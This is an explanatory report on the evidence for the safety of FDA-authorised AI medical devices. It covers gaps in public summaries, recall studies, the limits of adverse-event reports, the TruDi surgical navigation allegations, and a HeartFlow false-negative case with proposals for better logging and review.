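A hospital that wants to know how a maker tested a device can start with the public summary the FDA posts when it authorises the device. The agency has authorised 1,614 AI-enabled devices, according to *Faster but Not Truer, Part 2*. In *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025) examined the summaries for 691 of them, cleared between 1995 and July 2023. They wrote a codebook of items to look for, and six team members recorded whether each summary included them.

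| Item | Devices whose summary reports it | Share of 691 |
|---|---|---|
| Adherence to an international safety standard | 344 | 49.8% |
| Results of a safety assessment | 195 | 28.2% |
| Performance in different groups of patients | 60 | 8.7% |
| Any potential risk to health | 42 | 6.1% |
| Possible user errors | 30 | 4.3% |
| Patient outcomes | 3 | 0.4% |

More than 95% of these public summaries mention no user error. The errors mentioned in the rest include misreading a result, which could cover a radiologist who accepts a wrong mark on a scan. A maker that follows IEC 62366-1 has to look for user errors that could cause harm, but the makers may well have done this work and left it out of the summaries.

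Safety reporting has also declined. Among devices cleared before 2021, 36.8% had a summary with safety assessment results, compared with 13.4% of those cleared later. The share with results for different groups of patients rose from 2.5% to 19.3%. The FDA recommended better monitoring of both safety and bias in 2021, so its recommendations alone don't explain why reporting on patient groups improved while safety reporting got worse.

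The reporting of safety assessments also varied by route to market. Most of the devices went through the 510(k) process, in which a maker shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Of these, 72.8% had no safety assessment in the summary, compared with 45% (9 of 20) of devices that went through the De Novo process, which is for new types of product with low to moderate risk.

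None of these figures shows how often makers publish the results of a summative evaluation, and no audit appears to have counted this. The closest example in Lin and colleagues' paper is BodyGuardian, a remote monitoring system. Their extract from its summary lists "usability testing" among the completed tests, but does not include how many people took part, what they had to do or what went wrong.

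An audit of public documents measures what makers disclose, not the quality of their work, so a maker may have run a test without publishing the result. A hospital has to choose between products using the evidence it can see, but it can ask the vendor for the test report, especially the number of participants in each user group and how many of them accepted wrong output.

Lui and Wang (2026) suggest in *The fairness paradox in public regulatory summaries* that a summary can contain plenty of technical detail and still give outsiders little basis for judging a device. They present this as a hypothesis about fairness, but BodyGuardian's list of tests also fits it.

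Evidence that devices help patients is even harder to find. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* is a census of devices authorised up to December 2025. The researchers ran automated searches of PubMed, a database of medical papers, and followed links to trials from the FDA's summaries. They could have missed some trials, but even if they had missed 50, fewer than 4% of the devices would have been tested on patient outcomes.

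### What recalls add

A recall shows that a maker or regulator considered a problem serious enough to act on. MedTech Dive reports that, of 950 AI devices authorised up to November 2024, 60 were involved in 182 recalls. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and the most common causes were errors in diagnosis or measurement. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, the paper behind these figures, found that most of the recalled products lacked clinical validation. Its count excludes any faults that companies fixed through software updates they did not label as recalls.

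Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 devices up to August 2024, by which time 43 had been recalled. They combined FDA reports with safety notices from 18 European countries and concluded that use-related problems triggered recalls most often.

Their data support this only weakly. Usage problems had been reported for 12 of the recalled devices, software problems for 11 and output problems for 10. One device could have all three, and a reported problem was not necessarily the reason for the recall. The estimated rate of recall was 3.3 times as high for devices with a reported usage problem, but the 95% interval runs from 0.97 to 10.7, which is consistent with anything from no association to a roughly tenfold increase.

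Even a recall for a software fault may not involve the AI model. The recalls that Lin and colleagues list include software that could bring up a different patient when a doctor compared scans, and a display that was misleading and out of sync. An accurate model would not prevent either problem, but a good interface test might find both.

### What reaches the FDA's database

The FDA collects reports of adverse events in a public database called MAUDE. Manufacturers, importers and facilities such as hospitals must report certain events, and patients and clinicians can report voluntarily. Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions that would likely cause death or serious injury if they happened again.

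In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) linked AI devices to 943 reports from 2010 to 2023. Two products, a system that identifies microbes and a home glucose meter, account for 63% of the reports. They warn against concluding that these products are unusually dangerous, because the products' makers may report more diligently.

The database also doesn't record how often people use each device. If one product has 50 reports from a million uses and another has 5 from 10,000, the second has ten times the reporting rate despite having a tenth as many reports. *Tracking the Presence of Software as a Medical Device* notes that under-reporting also prevents anyone from using the database to work out how common a type of event is.

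Many reports are too incomplete to investigate. None of the 943 reports gave the location of the event, and 32% lacked a date. Two were coded as deaths, but in one the patient's spouse said the death was unrelated to the glucose meter, and in the other nothing indicated that the meter was involved.

Some of the most important human-factors problems may never be reported. Babic and colleagues imagine triage software that doctors find useless and ignore. Nobody files a report, because nobody is injured and nothing has broken. Adam Hart's case would probably not have produced a report either, since the alert did not malfunction and the patient never received the fluids. A radiologist who misses a cancer that the software did not mark may not realise that the software affected the search.

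Other faults can't be detected from a single case. If software estimates that a patient has an 80% chance of having a disease and the patient doesn't have it, the software may still be working properly. But if only 30 of 100 patients given that estimate have the disease, the estimate is clearly too high. Finding this fault requires comparing predictions with outcomes across many patients, which individual reports don't allow.

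### Algorithm faults and use errors

*Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports* (2024) classified 108 of 429 reports about AI devices (25.2%) as possibly related to the AI. Another 148 (34.5%) contained too little information to tell.

In an earlier set of 266 reports, from 2015 to October 2021, about 82% concerned problems in capturing data, such as scans that stopped midway. One model of mammography machine accounted for most of these. Only 25 reports were mainly about an algorithm that produced a wrong or inaccurate result, and 18 were mainly about how someone had used the device.

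Ten of those 18 reports (56%) described harm to a patient, compared with 13% of the reports on device problems. Use errors may be more dangerous, but people may also be less likely to report a mistake when nobody gets hurt. A broken scanner needs repair, so it attracts attention whether or not anyone is hurt.

Use errors are also hard to separate from poor design. Five of the 266 reports concerned people whose home heart monitor showed "normal sinus rhythm" before or during a heart attack. The device checks for irregular rhythms and cannot detect a heart attack, so the manufacturer attributed the events to use error. At least one user took the result to mean that nothing was wrong and delayed seeking help. The label stated the limitation, but a person with chest pain is more likely to see it if it appears next to the result.

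Babic and colleagues describe a similar problem for clinicians. Some software could present a risk as log odds, a scale convenient for statisticians. A value of 0.85 on that scale means a probability of about 70%, but a doctor could easily read it as 85%, even though the algorithm was working correctly. The database does not track how often such misreadings occur.

A later Reuters investigation, carried by Tuoi Tre News as *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), found at least 1,401 reports between 2021 and October 2025 about devices on the FDA's AI list. At least 115 of them mentioned problems with software, algorithms or programming. At least 16 reports claimed that Medtronic's AI-assisted heart monitors had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic said that its device had missed only one abnormal rhythm. It attributed some of the incidents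 to "user confusion" and some to problems with the data display, but did not fully explain each one. These two causes can overlap, because user confusion often results from a bad display.

### Reports on AI-assisted surgery

The most serious allegations in the Reuters investigation concern TruDi, a navigation system that shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. Its seller, Acclarent, announced in 2021 that the software would use machine learning. In the roughly three years before the announcement, the FDA had received seven reports of malfunctions and one of an injury. Between the announcement and November 2025, it received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events, and at least 10 people were reportedly injured. Most of the injury reports alleged that the system had misinformed surgeons about where their instruments were.

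Reports per year rose about ninefold, which is a good reason to investigate but not good evidence that AI caused the injuries. Hospitals may have used the system much more often after 2021, lawsuits and publicity can prompt people to report events they would otherwise have ignored, and the FDA sometimes receives several reports about one incident.

Two patients who had strokes are suing, alleging that the AI contributed to their injuries. They had the same surgeon, so their cases are not independent evidence about the system. Acclarent denies the allegations. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, says that there is no credible evidence of a causal link and that the reports show only that a TruDi system was in use.

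According to Tuoi Tre News, the navigation system's AI identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and calculates the shortest valid path between two points that the surgeon chooses. Most of the alleged errors concern the position of the instruments, which a navigation system has to track with or without AI. If the displayed position was wrong, the fault could have been in the tracking, in the alignment of the patient's head with the scan, or in the new software.

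A detailed log could help settle this if it recorded the position displayed on the screen at each moment, the scan that position was based on, and any warnings. Investigators could then compare the displayed position with the site of the injury on a later scan. If the two matched, they would look more closely at how the surgeon had used the information. The FDA's public reports do not contain such logs.

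### A false negative in a heart scan

The cause is clearer in a case that Babic and colleagues describe. In January 2019, a patient had a HeartFlow analysis, which uses a CT scan to estimate blood flow through the heart's arteries. The result was negative. The patient later developed serious chest pain, and another CT scan led doctors to discover that the first result was wrong. They urgently referred the patient for cardiac catheterisation, in which a doctor passes a thin tube into the heart's arteries.

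HeartFlow investigated and concluded that an analyst had made a mistake and the software was not at fault. The database still lists the event as an injury associated with the device, so anyone counting injuries by product would include it and might attribute it to the algorithm.

A good log would keep the software's first outline of the arteries, each change the analyst made and the final result. Investigators could then tell whether the "analyst's mistake" was spoiling a correct outline or failing to correct a wrong one. The second would involve an algorithm fault as well as a use error, and the company would need to improve the software as well as the training. A log that recorded only the scan and the final result, as at level 2 of IEEE 7001's scale for investigators, would not show which had happened. The fuller log would not have protected this patient, but the company could have used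 it to look for the same mistake in other patients' results.

A display that showed the hospital's doctors how reliable the result was might have helped earlier. Software of this kind estimates the ratio of blood pressure beyond a narrowing to the pressure before it, and doctors commonly treat 0.80 or less as a sign of restricted flow. In another report to the FDA, a first analysis gave 0.83 and 0.92 for two arteries, and a second gave less than 0.50 and 0.74. Because 0.92 is well above the threshold, showing the number beside the word "negative" would not have been enough to show how reliable the result was. The display would also have to mark any stretch of artery where the image was poor or the analyst had redrawn the outline. Babic and colleagues do not say whether the 2019 scan had such a stretch.

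The hospital's doctors could presumably have disregarded the negative result and ordered another test, but they had little reason to until the chest pain began. An override would have been more useful inside the company, before the result went out. For example, HeartFlow could require a second analyst to approve any change that turns a positive result negative, and let that analyst restore the software's version. This would catch correct outlines that the first analyst had spoiled. To catch wrong outlines that the first analyst had left alone, a second analyst would also have to check a sample of the unchanged negative results.
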